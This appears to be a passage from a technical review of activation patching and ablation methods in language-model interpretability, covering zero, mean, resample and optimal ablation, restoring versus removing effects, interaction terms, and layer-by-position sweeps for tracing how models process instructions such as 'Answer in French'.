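Grant and colleagues use this network to study a related intervention, which adds the difference between the two classes' means to a class-B state. The network then assigns both class-B states to class A. In one case it does so only because the third unit becomes active, although that unit is inactive for every natural state. They conclude that the patch works only by such an unnatural route, but in the other case the first unit produces the class-A result, as it does for one of the natural class-A states. As a check, they move the patched states to the nearest point between the natural class-A states, and the change of class disappears. This is weak evidence for their conclusion, because the nearest point is the average from the previous paragraph, which the network doesn't assign to class A anyway.

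With resampling, the replacement value comes from a real prompt, but its combination with the rest of the model's state may be new. Grant and colleagues give another example, a network whose output depends on the sign of $h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4$. On natural inputs, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives +1 and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only $h_2$ from the second state into the first produces (1, 3, 1, 1), which gives −1. The patch reproduces the full effect of switching inputs, even though $h_2$ normally makes no difference to the output because $h_1$ cancels it. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models.

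Mismatched states are common, though. Grant and colleagues tested three intervention methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: adding a difference between means, replacing activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, and swapping a learned part of an activation between prompts. They compared the resulting activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one set of points has to move to match another. All three methods produced activations further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other. None of these methods is zero, mean or resample ablation of a whole component, so the results don't show how those ablations rank.

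Li and Janson argue that nearly every intervention inside a network produces an unnatural overall state. A neuron's value can usually be recovered almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, and changing that neuron alone breaks the relationship. An unnatural state is therefore not a useful reason by itself to reject an ablation. For many purposes, a deviation is harmless if it has no effect on later layers, for example when their weights multiply it by zero. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far an intervention moves the activations and repeat it in different contexts, because a deviation that has no effect in one context can change the output in another.

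### Importing a rival instruction

Resampling can also insert a wrong answer into the model when the other prompt has a different answer. Miller and colleagues show this with a task in which Pythia-2.8B names which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it chose the correct sport about 33% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When they resampled from prompts about athletes in other sports, it was right 0% of the time, because the replacement activations carried information about those other sports.

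Suppose a head's output on a prompt with "Answer in French" is replaced with its output on the same prompt with "Answer in German". If the head adds 3 to the logit of "froid" minus the logit of "kalt" under the French instruction, subtracts 3 under the German one, and adds nothing without an instruction, then resampling lowers the logit difference by 6. Half of this drop comes from losing the French instruction and half from gaining the German one. The total correctly measures how much the head distinguishes the two instructions, but it is twice the drop from deleting the French instruction.

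Drawing the replacement activation at random from a mixed pool of prompts still brings in whichever instruction the drawn prompt contains, so only the average effect over many draws is informative. That average can differ from the effect of patching in the mean activation, because a nonlinear model's output for an average input need not equal its average output over the individual inputs.

### Searching for the least harmful constant

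Li and Janson separate two ways in which a replacement can damage a prediction. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt. What they call spoofing is the insertion of false or contradictory information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or in a way it never treated any prompt in training. They want to measure deletion alone, so they search for the constant that does the least damage:

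$$a^* = \underset{a}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathcal{L}\big(M(x \mid \mathrm{do}(c = a)),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts for the task, $M(x)$ is the full model's prediction and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated prediction is from $M(x)$. The search for $a^*$ starts from the mean and uses gradient descent. Because $a^*$ is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about any particular one. If another constant does more damage, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

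They applied this optimal ablation to every attention head and feed-forward block of GPT-2 small on the name task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as random resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from the usual methods was therefore avoidable without giving the model any more information.

Li and Janson also compared how the methods rank the components. As a benchmark, they resampled from a matched sentence that differed only in its names, which disrupts the model less. The rank correlation with this benchmark was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for both mean ablation and random resampling, and 0.590 for zero ablation. So besides exaggerating effects, zero ablation ranks the components noticeably differently from the benchmark.

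The choice of ablation method also affects judgements about whole circuits. Li and Janson searched for the best circuit with 1,000 connections under each method. With optimal ablation, the damage was 32% lower than with matched resampling, 62% lower than with the mean and 88% lower than with random resampling. These gaps don't prove that the optimally ablated circuit is closer to what the model normally does. Optimal ablation uses constants that make the remaining components perform well, and Li and Janson concede that it may bring out mechanisms the model didn't use before. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity, but Wang and colleagues found backup heads in the name circuit, which weakens that argument.

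For instructions, the set $\mathcal{D}$ has to be chosen as carefully as the reference set for a mean. If every prompt in it says "Answer in French", the best constant is one that makes the model answer in French. In the invented case, the search would find 3 and the ablation would show no effect. Using prompts with various instructions, or prompts with and without this one, avoids the problem.

Optimal ablation can also replace the tokens themselves. On the facts task in GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson hid the subject with a learned constant instead of Gaussian noise, then restored five attention layers at a time at the last position. Recovery peaked at 42.6%, in layers 30 to 34, compared with a peak of 20.2% under noise. In windows centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 1.7%, down from 7.0% under noise, so the result was more sharply localised. Training a constant for the instruction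 span in the same way would produce a kind of neutral filler without having to write one by hand.

### Matching the replacement to the question

The best way to measure how much of an instruction's effect passes through a component is to resample the component's activation from a prompt with the same question but neutral text of equal length in place of the instruction. This matches the definition of an indirect effect, which sets the component to the value it would have under the other prompt. A mean activation doesn't fit that definition because, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues note, no input produces it. The interaction effects they derive are undefined for means for the same reason.

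Resampling between the French and German instructions is suitable for finding which component distinguishes the two languages, provided that the experimenter reports the scores of both answers. A mean over many languages is better for testing what happens when the model loses the information about which language to use, because it doesn't push the output strongly towards any one alternative.

Sometimes the target is the more general signal that the prompt contains a command at all. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for a similar purpose, finding the mechanism that makes GPT-2 output a name in the first place. Li and Janson's results make zero ablation a poor choice for this. Using a mean over ordinary text without commands would also remove the signal and would probably do less unrelated damage. Optimal ablation instead tests whether the model could still follow the instruction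 without any information from the component.

Zero ablation can also miss a component that matters. For example, a head might subtract 2 units from the score for French by default and output zero when the prompt includes an instruction to use French. Setting its output to zero on the instructed prompt changes nothing, but resampling it from the uninstructed prompt lowers the score for French by 2 units.

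## Restoring the instruction's effect and removing it

Zero, mean and resample ablation all remove something from a run that has the instruction. The first French example instead copied the vector at "is" from the instructed run into the uninstructed one. Removing the instruction's effect and restoring it test different things, and on some tasks they produce almost unrelated rankings of a model's attention heads.

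Restoring, or denoising, puts a component's instructed activation into a run without the instruction. If the model then answers "froid", that activation was enough to produce French without the instruction in the prompt. Removing, or noising, puts the uninstructed activation into a run with the instruction. If the model falls back to "cold", the French answer depended on the component's instructed activation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the first as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour and the second as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it, and they stress that neither result implies the other. Pola and Balasubramanian treat a flipped answer after patching an instruction's keyword as evidence of sufficiency.

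*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a case where the two tests gave different results in a transformer trained on two copying tasks. Under one training condition, removing the attention sublayer of layer 2 left the "copy-last" task largely intact, yet restoring the keys and values that this sublayer reads brought accuracy on the task back to normal. The sublayer was therefore sufficient but not necessary for the task. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the removal used a mean and the restoration used activations from a specific prompt.

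Knowing that an activation is sufficient to restore an effect also reveals little about where the model computes that effect. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the comparison prompt consists of random words, removing activations shows that the model needs the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Restoring activations identifies only the neuron, because its activation already reflects everything upstream. Similarly, restoring a late vector at "is" can fully restore the French output without showing which heads wrote the relevant information to that position.

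### Components that work together or replace each other

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, bring information to the token "is". A's information is that the reply should be in a foreign language, and B's is that the language is French. In an AND circuit, a later neuron, C, raises the logit of "froid" only if it receives both pieces of information. In an OR circuit, A and B each bring the complete instruction, and C needs input from only one of the heads. Let the logit difference be 4 when C is active and −4 when it isn't. The table gives the logit difference after each patch, and the results for B are the same as for A.

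| Circuit | Restore A | Restore C | Remove A | Remove C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: C needs both heads | −4 | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| OR: C needs either head | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |

In the AND circuit, restoring A alone does nothing because B still lacks the instruction, so restoring one component at a time identifies only C. Removing the instruction's effect from one component at a time identifies all three. In the OR circuit, removal identifies only C because the remaining head still supplies the instruction. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that real transformers contain AND structures where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures where heads are redundant.

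In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) add a third type, the ADDER, in which each input contributes separately and restoring and removing both find every input. They used the distinction to sort the connections in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary name task. They classed a connection as part of an AND if only removing found it, an OR if only restoring found it, and an ADDER if both did. They then deleted one or two connections into the same component. Deleting two did about as much damage as deleting one for ANDs, and considerably more for ADDERs. For ORs, deleting one did little damage.

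The sorting depends on how many connections each search keeps. If the removing search keeps many more than the restoring search, some ADDER connections will look like ANDs, so Chen and colleagues kept the two numbers about equal. This convention is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee the correct types. Their labels did fit earlier findings about the circuit. ORs almost always joined heads with the same function, and ANDs typically joined heads with different functions.

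Most automatic searches for circuits work by removal, so they tend to miss redundant components. Some leave each harmless deletion in place before testing the next connection. In an OR circuit, such a search deletes whichever head it tests first and keeps the other, so the result depends on the order. When Chen and colleagues combined removal with restoration, repeated searches agreed more closely. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the name task, two runs differed on about 22 fewer connections on average with one search method and 90 fewer with another. Deleting the combined circuits also damaged performance more, which suggests that they included more of the redundant parts. However, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the combined circuits were no better at reproducing the full model's output on their own.

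### Separating the interaction from the indirect effect

Real components rarely behave like perfect gates, but the difference between the two directions is still measurable. Let $a$ be the instructed prompt, $a'$ the uninstructed one, and $M(a)$ the component's activation on $a$. Then $Y(a', M(a))$ is the logit difference after restoring, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the logit difference after removing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the effects of the two patches as

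$$\mathrm{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a'), \qquad \mathrm{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')).$$

PIE stands for pure indirect effect and NIE for natural indirect effect. Subtracting one from the other gives the interaction effect:

$$\mathrm{INT} = \mathrm{NIE} - \mathrm{PIE} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a').$$

Removing the instruction's effect therefore measures PIE + INT, while restoring it measures PIE alone. INT is the amount by which the component's effect grows when the rest of the model also receives the instruction. The formula is symmetric, so INT is also the amount by which the component's activation changes the effect of everything else. Epidemiologists use the same quantity, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* calls the mediated interaction.

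The interaction arises because later layers receive the sum of what the component writes and what the residual stream carries past it. Call these $h$ and $r$ on the instructed prompt and $h'$ and $r'$ on the uninstructed one, and let $\Phi$ be the function that turns them into the logit difference. Then

$$\mathrm{PIE} = \Phi(r', h) - \Phi(r', h'), \qquad \mathrm{NIE} = \Phi(r, h) - \Phi(r, h').$$

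Both patches switch the component between $h$ and $h'$, but in different runs. Their effects generally differ because attention, normalization and feed-forward blocks are nonlinear. If the later layers were linear, the contribution of each run's other activations would cancel out and the two effects would be equal.

What remains is the pure direct effect, $\mathrm{PDE} = Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$, the change when everything except the component sees the instruction. The total effect is then

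$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathrm{PIE} + \mathrm{PDE} + \mathrm{INT}.$$

Vig and colleagues found in their work on gender bias that the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect, which means INT was small.

The term "natural indirect effect" is used in two ways. Pearl defined it with the treatment withheld, which makes it the restoring effect, here the PIE, and Vig and colleagues follow him. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention that reserves the term for the removing direction. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* uses the clearer terms "pure" and "total" natural indirect effect. In Pearl's notation, the removing effect is minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from the instructed prompt to the uninstructed one. In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the two definitions give the same number.

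### Two invented components

Suppose again that the logit difference is 4 with the instruction and −4 without it, a total effect of 8. The table shows two components for which the two patching directions give different results.

| | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference after restoring | −3 | 3 |
| Logit difference after removing | −1 | 3.5 |
| PIE | −3 − (−4) = 1 | 3 − (−4) = 7 |
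| NIE | 4 − (−1) = 5 | 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 |
| INT | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0.5 − 7 = −6.5 |

Restoring the first component recovers only an eighth of the total effect, but removing it eliminates five eighths. The component has most of its effect when other parts of the model have also processed the instruction. It might be a head that signals "use the language named earlier", which is useful only if other heads can supply the language. An experimenter who only tested restoring components would probably dismiss this one.

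Restoring the second component alone recovers seven eighths of the effect, yet removing it changes little. Other components might carry the same instruction, or later layers might already be responding as strongly as they can. The rest of the model might also compensate for the removal, which researchers call self-repair. An INT of −6.5 is compatible with all three explanations.

The AND and OR circuits are the extremes. For head A, PIE is 0, NIE is 8 and INT is 8 in the AND circuit, while PIE is 8, NIE is 0 and INT is −8 in the OR circuit. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* recounts a medical version of the AND case from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two together attack a disease. Neither the drug nor the protein does anything alone, so the direct and pure indirect effects are both zero and the whole benefit is interaction.

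### How far the directions disagree in real models

Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed the average PIE and NIE of every attention head on five tasks and compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task where the comparison prompt changed one word between singular and plural. On the name task, it was 0.919 when the comparison prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three new names. It was 0.603 on the gender-bias task and 0.513 on the task of completing a year with a later one. The rankings differed more in larger models, where the correlation fell to 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on the name task with new names and to 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on the year task.

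These correlations cover all heads, including the many with almost no effect in either direction. Tiny differences can reorder those heads, so a low correlation alone doesn't show that the two directions give different results for the important heads. On the name task, though, the results for the important heads do differ. The table gives results for four heads of GPT-2 small, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts with new names, with each head's rank among 144 in brackets. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

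| Head | Role in the circuit | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | copies the right name into the answer | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | copies the right name into the answer | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L5H5 | helps detect that a name has occurred before | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| L10H7 | works against the right name | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

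Restoring L9H9 has a larger effect than restoring any other head, but the interaction cancels almost nine tenths of that effect when the rest of the model runs on the original sentence. Removing L9H6 improves the logit difference, so a study that only removed heads would rank it among the most harmful, although it can raise the correct name's score considerably on its own.

L5H5 shows the opposite pattern, probably in part because the comparison prompt replaces the two original names with three new ones. Restoring a signal about which name occurred twice therefore gives later heads no useful name to copy. Similarly, if a head only signals where the prompt names a language, restoring its output could be of no use to later heads once an experimenter has deleted those words.

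The sign of INT doesn't identify the mechanism. L10H7 and L5H5 both have a positive INT, but L10H7 harms performance, and the interaction only makes it less harmful. The experimenters had to remove heads together to find out which components a head interacts with.

### Removing groups of heads

For two components A and B, the combined effect of removing both is

$$\mathrm{NIE}(A, B) = \mathrm{NIE}(A) + \mathrm{NIE}(B) + \mathrm{xINT}(A, B),$$

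where xINT, the cross-interaction, is the change in one component's removing effect once the other is already gone. Its sign can be confusing. In the AND circuit, removing either head already costs 8, and removing both costs no more, so xINT is −8. In the OR circuit, removing either head costs nothing and removing both costs 8, so xINT is +8. These signs are the reverse of those for INT.

Some of GPT-2's backup heads fit the OR pattern. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing L10H2 alone lowered the logit difference by only 0.05, but removing it after the three main name-copying heads lowered it by a further 0.31. L11H2, which normally hurts performance, began to help once the main heads were removed. But three other backup heads with a negative INT had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were present, so a negative INT doesn't show that a head is a backup for any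 particular head.

The same can happen in feed-forward blocks. On the year task, removing one early block lowered the logit difference by 0.374 and removing another lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum of the two separate drops.

Removing the 26 heads of the name circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Removing all the heads had the smaller effect in 860 of the 1,000 pairs. With the circuit intact, removing the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44. With the circuit already removed, removing them raised it by about 1.1. These heads therefore favour the correct name when the circuit is intact and the wrong name when it is missing, so no single score describes the group's role. For the same reason, adding up single-head scores can give a wrong estimate of how much of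 an instruction passes through a set of heads.

### Why the comparison prompt matters

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the interaction. Let $\delta_M$ be the difference between the component's outputs on the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ the difference in what bypasses it. Let $\Psi$ be the function from the residual stream to the logit difference, and $z'$ the stream on the uninstructed prompt. The four runs are then the corners of a parallelogram:

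$$g(s,t) = \Psi(z' + s\,\delta_M + t\,\delta_B), \qquad s, t \in [0,1].$$

At $g(0,0)$ nothing has the instruction, at $g(1,0)$ only the component does, at $g(0,1)$ only the bypass does, and at $g(1,1)$ both do. The interaction is therefore

$$\mathrm{INT} = g(1,1) - g(0,1) - g(1,0) + g(0,0) = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial s\,\partial t}\, ds\, dt = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B,$$

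where $\bar H$ is the average over the parallelogram of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how $\Psi$ curves. It follows that

$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert\,\max \lVert\nabla^2\Psi\rVert.$$

The limit shrinks as the two runs become more alike. INT is zero if the component or its bypass doesn't change, or if the later layers just add the two contributions. In an experiment on six heads, the researchers moved each head's patched activation from its original value to its comparison value, and the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

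Researchers test circuit searches on transformers compiled from known programs, but these transformers mostly lack these interactions. In 99 of 129 such programs, INT was practically zero for every component and pair of inputs. A search method that does well on compiled transformers may still do badly on a trained language model.

None of the five tasks involves following an instruction, so applying the limit to instructions is an inference. Deleting "Answer in French." changes more of the prompt than replacing "French" with "German", so it will probably change both the component and its bypass more, which allows larger interactions. The interactions may not actually be larger, because the formula gives only an upper limit and the later layers may be nearly flat in the relevant directions.

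The number of edited words is also an unreliable guide to how closely the rankings agree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute high agreement to similar prompts and class the year task as one where the prompts differ more. But the year task's comparison prompt changes only the last two digits of a year, and agreement was about as low as with three new names. An experimenter can instead measure $\lVert\delta_M\rVert$ and $\lVert\delta_B\rVert$ from the saved activations, or compute INT for both a deleted and a swapped instruction.

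Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts for exploratory work, partly because restoring tends to miss components and removing tends to flag many. A small difference reduces both problems. For a first search on instructions, this favours changing the language the instruction asks for over deleting the sentence.

### Reporting the interaction instead of eliminating it

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against trying to avoid interactions by choosing very similar prompts or reporting only PIE. Similar prompts can hide relevant components; for example, swapping the two names hid heads that help detect a repeated name. Ranking by PIE with three new names also missed relevant heads. Its top 26 included only L5H5 of the nine heads that detect the repetition or pass on information needed for it, whereas the top 26 by NIE included all nine. To be sure of controlling for every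 interaction, an experimenter would have to test combinations of components, and even GPT-2 small's 144 heads have more than 10⁴³ combinations.

They also regard INT as informative, following *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015), which argues for this with hypothetical medical examples. Acid reflux can inflame the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. If the inflammation is reversible, it leads to cancer only while the reflux continues, so the effect is an interaction. Radiation can permanently damage the gonads and cause infertility long after exposure ends, which is a pure indirect effect. A vector that makes the model answer in French even after the instruction is removed resembles the radiation damage, whereas one that works only when other parts of the model can still read the instruction resembles the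 inflammation.

In GPT-2 small, INT matched the known roles of heads fairly well. It was negative for the heads that copy the name and for most of their backups, and positive for the heads that detect the repeated name. But these heads belong to a circuit with unusually distinct parts, which earlier researchers had already identified by removing groups of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues concede that INT would be harder to interpret if functions were spread across many components, as they may well be for instructions. Average PIE can also mislead, because for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, PIE varied between prompts by more than its average size. The spread across prompts should therefore be reported with the mean.

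Computing INT requires no runs beyond those for the two directions. If a study reports all four logit differences for each component, readers can calculate PIE, NIE and INT under any naming convention and see whether a component that looks unimportant in one direction matters in the other.

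## Tracing the instruction by layer and token position

After choosing the prompts, the replacement value and the direction, an experimenter has to decide where to patch. They usually start by sweeping the residual stream, patching it at one token position after one layer, recording the score, and repeating this for every combination of layer and position. The resulting grid shows at which token positions and layers replacing a single vector can switch the model from one instruction to another.

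Suppose a 32-layer model gets the source prompt "Answer in French. The opposite of hot is" and a target prompt that replaces "French" with "German". The activations at positions 1 and 2 are identical in both runs because the causal mask blocks information from later tokens, which leaves seven positions to patch. Patching each one at 33 depths, with the embeddings as depth 0, takes 7 × 33 = 231 runs. The table shows part of the resulting grid, with invented numbers in the middle rows. Each run has a logit difference, "froid" minus "kalt", and each entry is the fraction of the gap between the source and target differences that the patch closes.

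| Patch after layer | "French" | full stop | "hot" | "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 24 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

We can predict the first and last rows without running the experiment, so we can learn about the model only from the rows in between. At depth 0, the prompts differ only in the vector at position 3, so patching it turns the German prompt into the French one. After layer 32, only the vector at "is" determines the next token. For any pair of prompts that differ in one word, the sweep must therefore begin with the whole effect at that word and end with it at the last position.

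A patch at "French" after layer 8 changes what layers 9 to 32 read from that position, but anything layers 1 to 8 have already copied to other positions still comes from the German prompt. If the score is high after layer 8 and zero after layer 24, the reads that decided the answer happened in layers 9 to 24. The layer where the scores in a column fall therefore shows where the last useful read happened.

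"Last useful read" needs qualifying because a model can read the same information twice. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, and finds that a comma reads the answer token before it in two separate ranges of layers, either of which is enough. A patch between two such ranges would change only the later copy, so the score would depend on which copy had more influence on the output. A fall in the score therefore shows only that the remaining reads can no longer decide the answer by themselves.

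In the row for layer 16, no single patch closes more than 35% of the gap, because the information is by then spread over several positions. With logit differences of −4 and +4, that is too little to change any answer, so a sweep that reported only flip rates would show zeros across the whole row, as if the instruction had vanished. Patching several positions together can recover it, but patching all of them at one layer reproduces the source run, which is why *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* calls all-position patching uninformative. That study's prompts vary in length, so it matches positions by landmarks such as section headings and interpolates between them, which can pair unrelated words.

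*Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a complementary test, blocking all attention to the examples, and in some conditions to the instructions too, from a chosen layer onwards. If the model still translates, the positions of the sentence to be translated must already encode the task. Unlike a patch from the German prompt, masking doesn't insert a competing instruction, but it can disturb heads that normally attend to the masked text, because their attention shifts to other positions.

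### The onset layer

Pola and Balasubramanian used residual-stream patching to find the depth at which instruction following begins. Each of their prompts contains content, an instruction and a format directive such as "Final answer only: one word." The two prompts in a pair differ only in a keyword in the instruction. They used three basic tasks and two-hop versions, in which the model needs the result of one task to do the next.

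| Task | Content | First keyword and answer | Second keyword and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key–Value | glyph: sigma; fruit: orange | glyph, sigma | fruit, orange |
| Quote Attribution | Jack suggests the park, Ben the river | park, jack | river, ben |
| Letter Selection | the word "moonlight" | first, m | last, t |
| Key–Value, then first letter | color: indigo; animal: camel | color, i | animal, c |
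| Quote, then Key–Value | Ava suggests the mall and has a cat; Omar suggests the beach and has a dog | mall, cat | beach, dog |
| Quote, then first letter | Leo suggests the river, Paula the library | river, l | library, p |

They tested three instruction-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. At every layer they replaced the residual stream at one of three places: the keyword, a control span of the same length in the content, or the last position, which they call the answer bottleneck. They measured the flip rate. To each curve of flip rates they then fitted a single step. With $F_\ell$ for the flip rate at layer $\ell$, and $\bar F$ for the average on either side of a candidate boundary $k$, the fit chooses

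$$\hat k = \underset{k}{\arg\min}\left[\sum_{\ell \le k}\big(F_\ell - \bar F_{\le k}\big)^2 + \sum_{\ell > k}\big(F_\ell - \bar F_{>k}\big)^2\right]$$

with at least two layers on each side. The layer just before the step is the "onset".

On every task, keyword patches had high flip rates from the earliest layers up to the onset and rarely changed the answer after it. The onset came at about the same depth in the two-hop versions as in the basic tasks. Patches on the control span never flipped an answer. In the 8B model, patches at the last position had almost no effect before the onset and began to flip answers shortly after it. Pola and Balasubramanian conclude that by the onset the model has formed a policy from the instruction, and that later layers carry it out without going back to the keyword.

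Part of this pattern follows from the design, because a keyword curve has to start high and end at zero, and the fitting procedure finds a step in any curve. For example, over eight layers, flip rates of 1, 1, 1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0 would put the onset at the fourth layer, and so would a straight-line decline from 1 to 0. The informative results are where the curve falls and how steeply. Pola and Balasubramanian describe the fall as sharp and its location as consistent across models, though they note that its depth varies with the task and the model.

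Pola and Balasubramanian wanted this control to rule out effects of token position or attention routing, but it can't. In all of the example prompts, the content comes before the keyword, so the causal mask makes the content's activations identical in both runs. Patching the control span therefore replaces each vector with a copy of itself, which guarantees a flip rate of zero. The format directive would have been a better span to patch, because it comes after the keyword and the model could have copied information there.

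The last-position result is also odd, because its flip rate peaked below the keyword's. Pola and Balasubramanian interpret the lower peak as a weaker and more compressed influence. But patching the last position after the final layer must yield the source run's answer, as does patching the keyword at the embedding, so the two peaks should be about equal. Perhaps the sweep stopped before the final layer's output, or the patched token was not the last one, for example because a chat template added tokens after it.

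### Copying or executing

The fall in the keyword curve shows that the model no longer depends on the keyword's own position, but not that it has started to carry out the instruction. The curve would look the same whether execution came after the onset or before it. In the first case, a head might copy "fruit" to the last position in layer 12, and another head might look up "orange" in layer 20. The second case is possible because the content comes first in these prompts, so heads at the word "fruit" can already attend to "orange" and bring the answer to the keyword's position before anything leaves it.

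The experiment can't separate these cases because both prompts contain the same content. The model answers "orange" whether the patch carries "fruit" or "orange". Giving the source prompt a different list, such as "glyph: alpha; fruit: apple", would separate them. The patched model would answer "orange" if the vector held the name of the field, and "apple" if it held the value the model had already looked up. The two-hop tasks don't resolve this either. A head that copies the keyword away in a certain layer would do so however many steps followed, so copying also predicts the same onset.

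Other studies interpret similar curves as evidence of copying. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) patched the residual stream of a Llama model layer by layer on questions that add a number of days to a weekday. Patches at the position of the starting day stopped working after about layer 17, which the study interprets as evidence that a head in layer 18 copies the day to the last position. The number of days to add had reached the last position by layer 15. The answer also appeared there at about layer 18, so an onset at layer 17 would have been a fairly good estimate of when the model did the addition. This agreement depends on the model adding the two numbers as soon as both reach the last position.

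The copy may pass through other positions before it reaches the end of the prompt. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) blocks attention from the words around a name to the name itself and leaves all other attention intact. With two of its prompt templates, later positions then attended much less to the name, and the model often failed to copy it. Restoring the blocked attention in one or two layers was enough for the surrounding words to pick up what the model needed. A sweep that covers only the keyword and the last position would miss such intermediate positions, including any that hold a summary of the instruction built before the model reaches the query. Bigoulaeva and colleagues investigate whether models build such a summary.

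The onset is therefore best read as the layer by which the keyword's information has left the keyword's token position. This covers only part of the instruction, because both Key–Value prompts contain the same command, to return the value of the requested field, and differ only in which field is requested. Comparing them can't reveal states that represent the command itself, just as comparing "Answer in French" with "Answer in German" can't. Letter Selection comes closest to changing the operation, since finding the first letter differs from finding the last. To trace a whole instruction, the experimenter would have to patch the entire instruction span and compare it with neutral text of the same length.

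### Getting one prompt's request answered from another prompt's story

Variengien and Winsor (2023) had already used different content in the two prompts in *Look Before You Leap*. They built 15 retrieval tasks in six areas: question answering, translation, factual recall, keeping track of quantities, repeating patterns, and Python code. Each prompt combines a context $C$, such as a short story, with a request $R$, such as a question about it. Any request can be paired with any context from the same task, so $R_1(C_2)$, the answer to the first prompt's request in the second prompt's context, always exists.

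Suppose the source prompt contains a story about Alice in London and a request for the city, and the target prompt contains a story about Bob in Paris and a request for the main character. The experimenters copied the residual stream at the last position from the source run into the target run, one layer at a time, and recorded the probabilities of three answers. "Bob", or $R_2(C_2)$, means the patch left the answer unchanged. "London", or $R_1(C_1)$, means the patch carried over the answer already computed in the source run. "Paris", or $R_1(C_2)$, means the model applied the source's request to the target's story.

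"Paris" is much stronger evidence than "London" that the vector carried a request. The source run never processed a story about Paris, so its vector can't contain that answer. The target run did process "Paris", but its question was about the character. To answer "Paris", later layers had to apply the patched vector's request for a city to the target story. Patching the French example into "The opposite of big is" and checking for "petit" relies on the same logic. A patch that only destroyed the target's question might also produce "Paris" occasionally, since the model could answer with any detail of the story. Variengien and Winsor account for this by scaling accuracy so that 0 corresponds to answering a random request and 1 to the unpatched model.

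In Pythia-2.8b, on one version of the story questions, patching before layer 13 left the answer unchanged. Between layers 14 and 15 the normalized accuracy for $R_1(C_2)$ jumped from 0 to 1, and its probability was highest at layer 16. After layer 27 the model gave the source's own answer with more than 80% of the normal probability. (The written definitions of the first and last of these limits have the labels $R_1(C_1)$ and $R_2(C_2)$ the wrong way round, in the 2023 version and in the one published at the ICLR conference in 2025. The plotted results and the surrounding description make the intended order clear.)

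In Pythia-2.8b, the request reaches the last position by about layer 15, but the answer doesn't dominate there until about layer 27. A single onset layer would not distinguish these two events. If Pythia-2.8b is typical, the request can arrive well before the layer where the model has carried it out.

Variengien and Winsor tested this on 18 models, from GPT-2 small with 125 million parameters to Llama 2 with 70 billion, and kept the 106 combinations of model and task on which the model was more than 70% accurate. In 98 of them, patching the best layer gave $R_1(C_2)$ at least 70% of the normalized probability. Patching also worked when one prompt put the question before the story and the other put it after, so the vector can't just record the layout of the text. The main exception was pattern repetition in large models. They suspect that large models do this simple task redundantly in overlapping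 layers, leaving no layer that holds the request but not yet the answer. In Llama 2 70B, the best layers for all tasks fell between 39 and 43, and they could not explain why.

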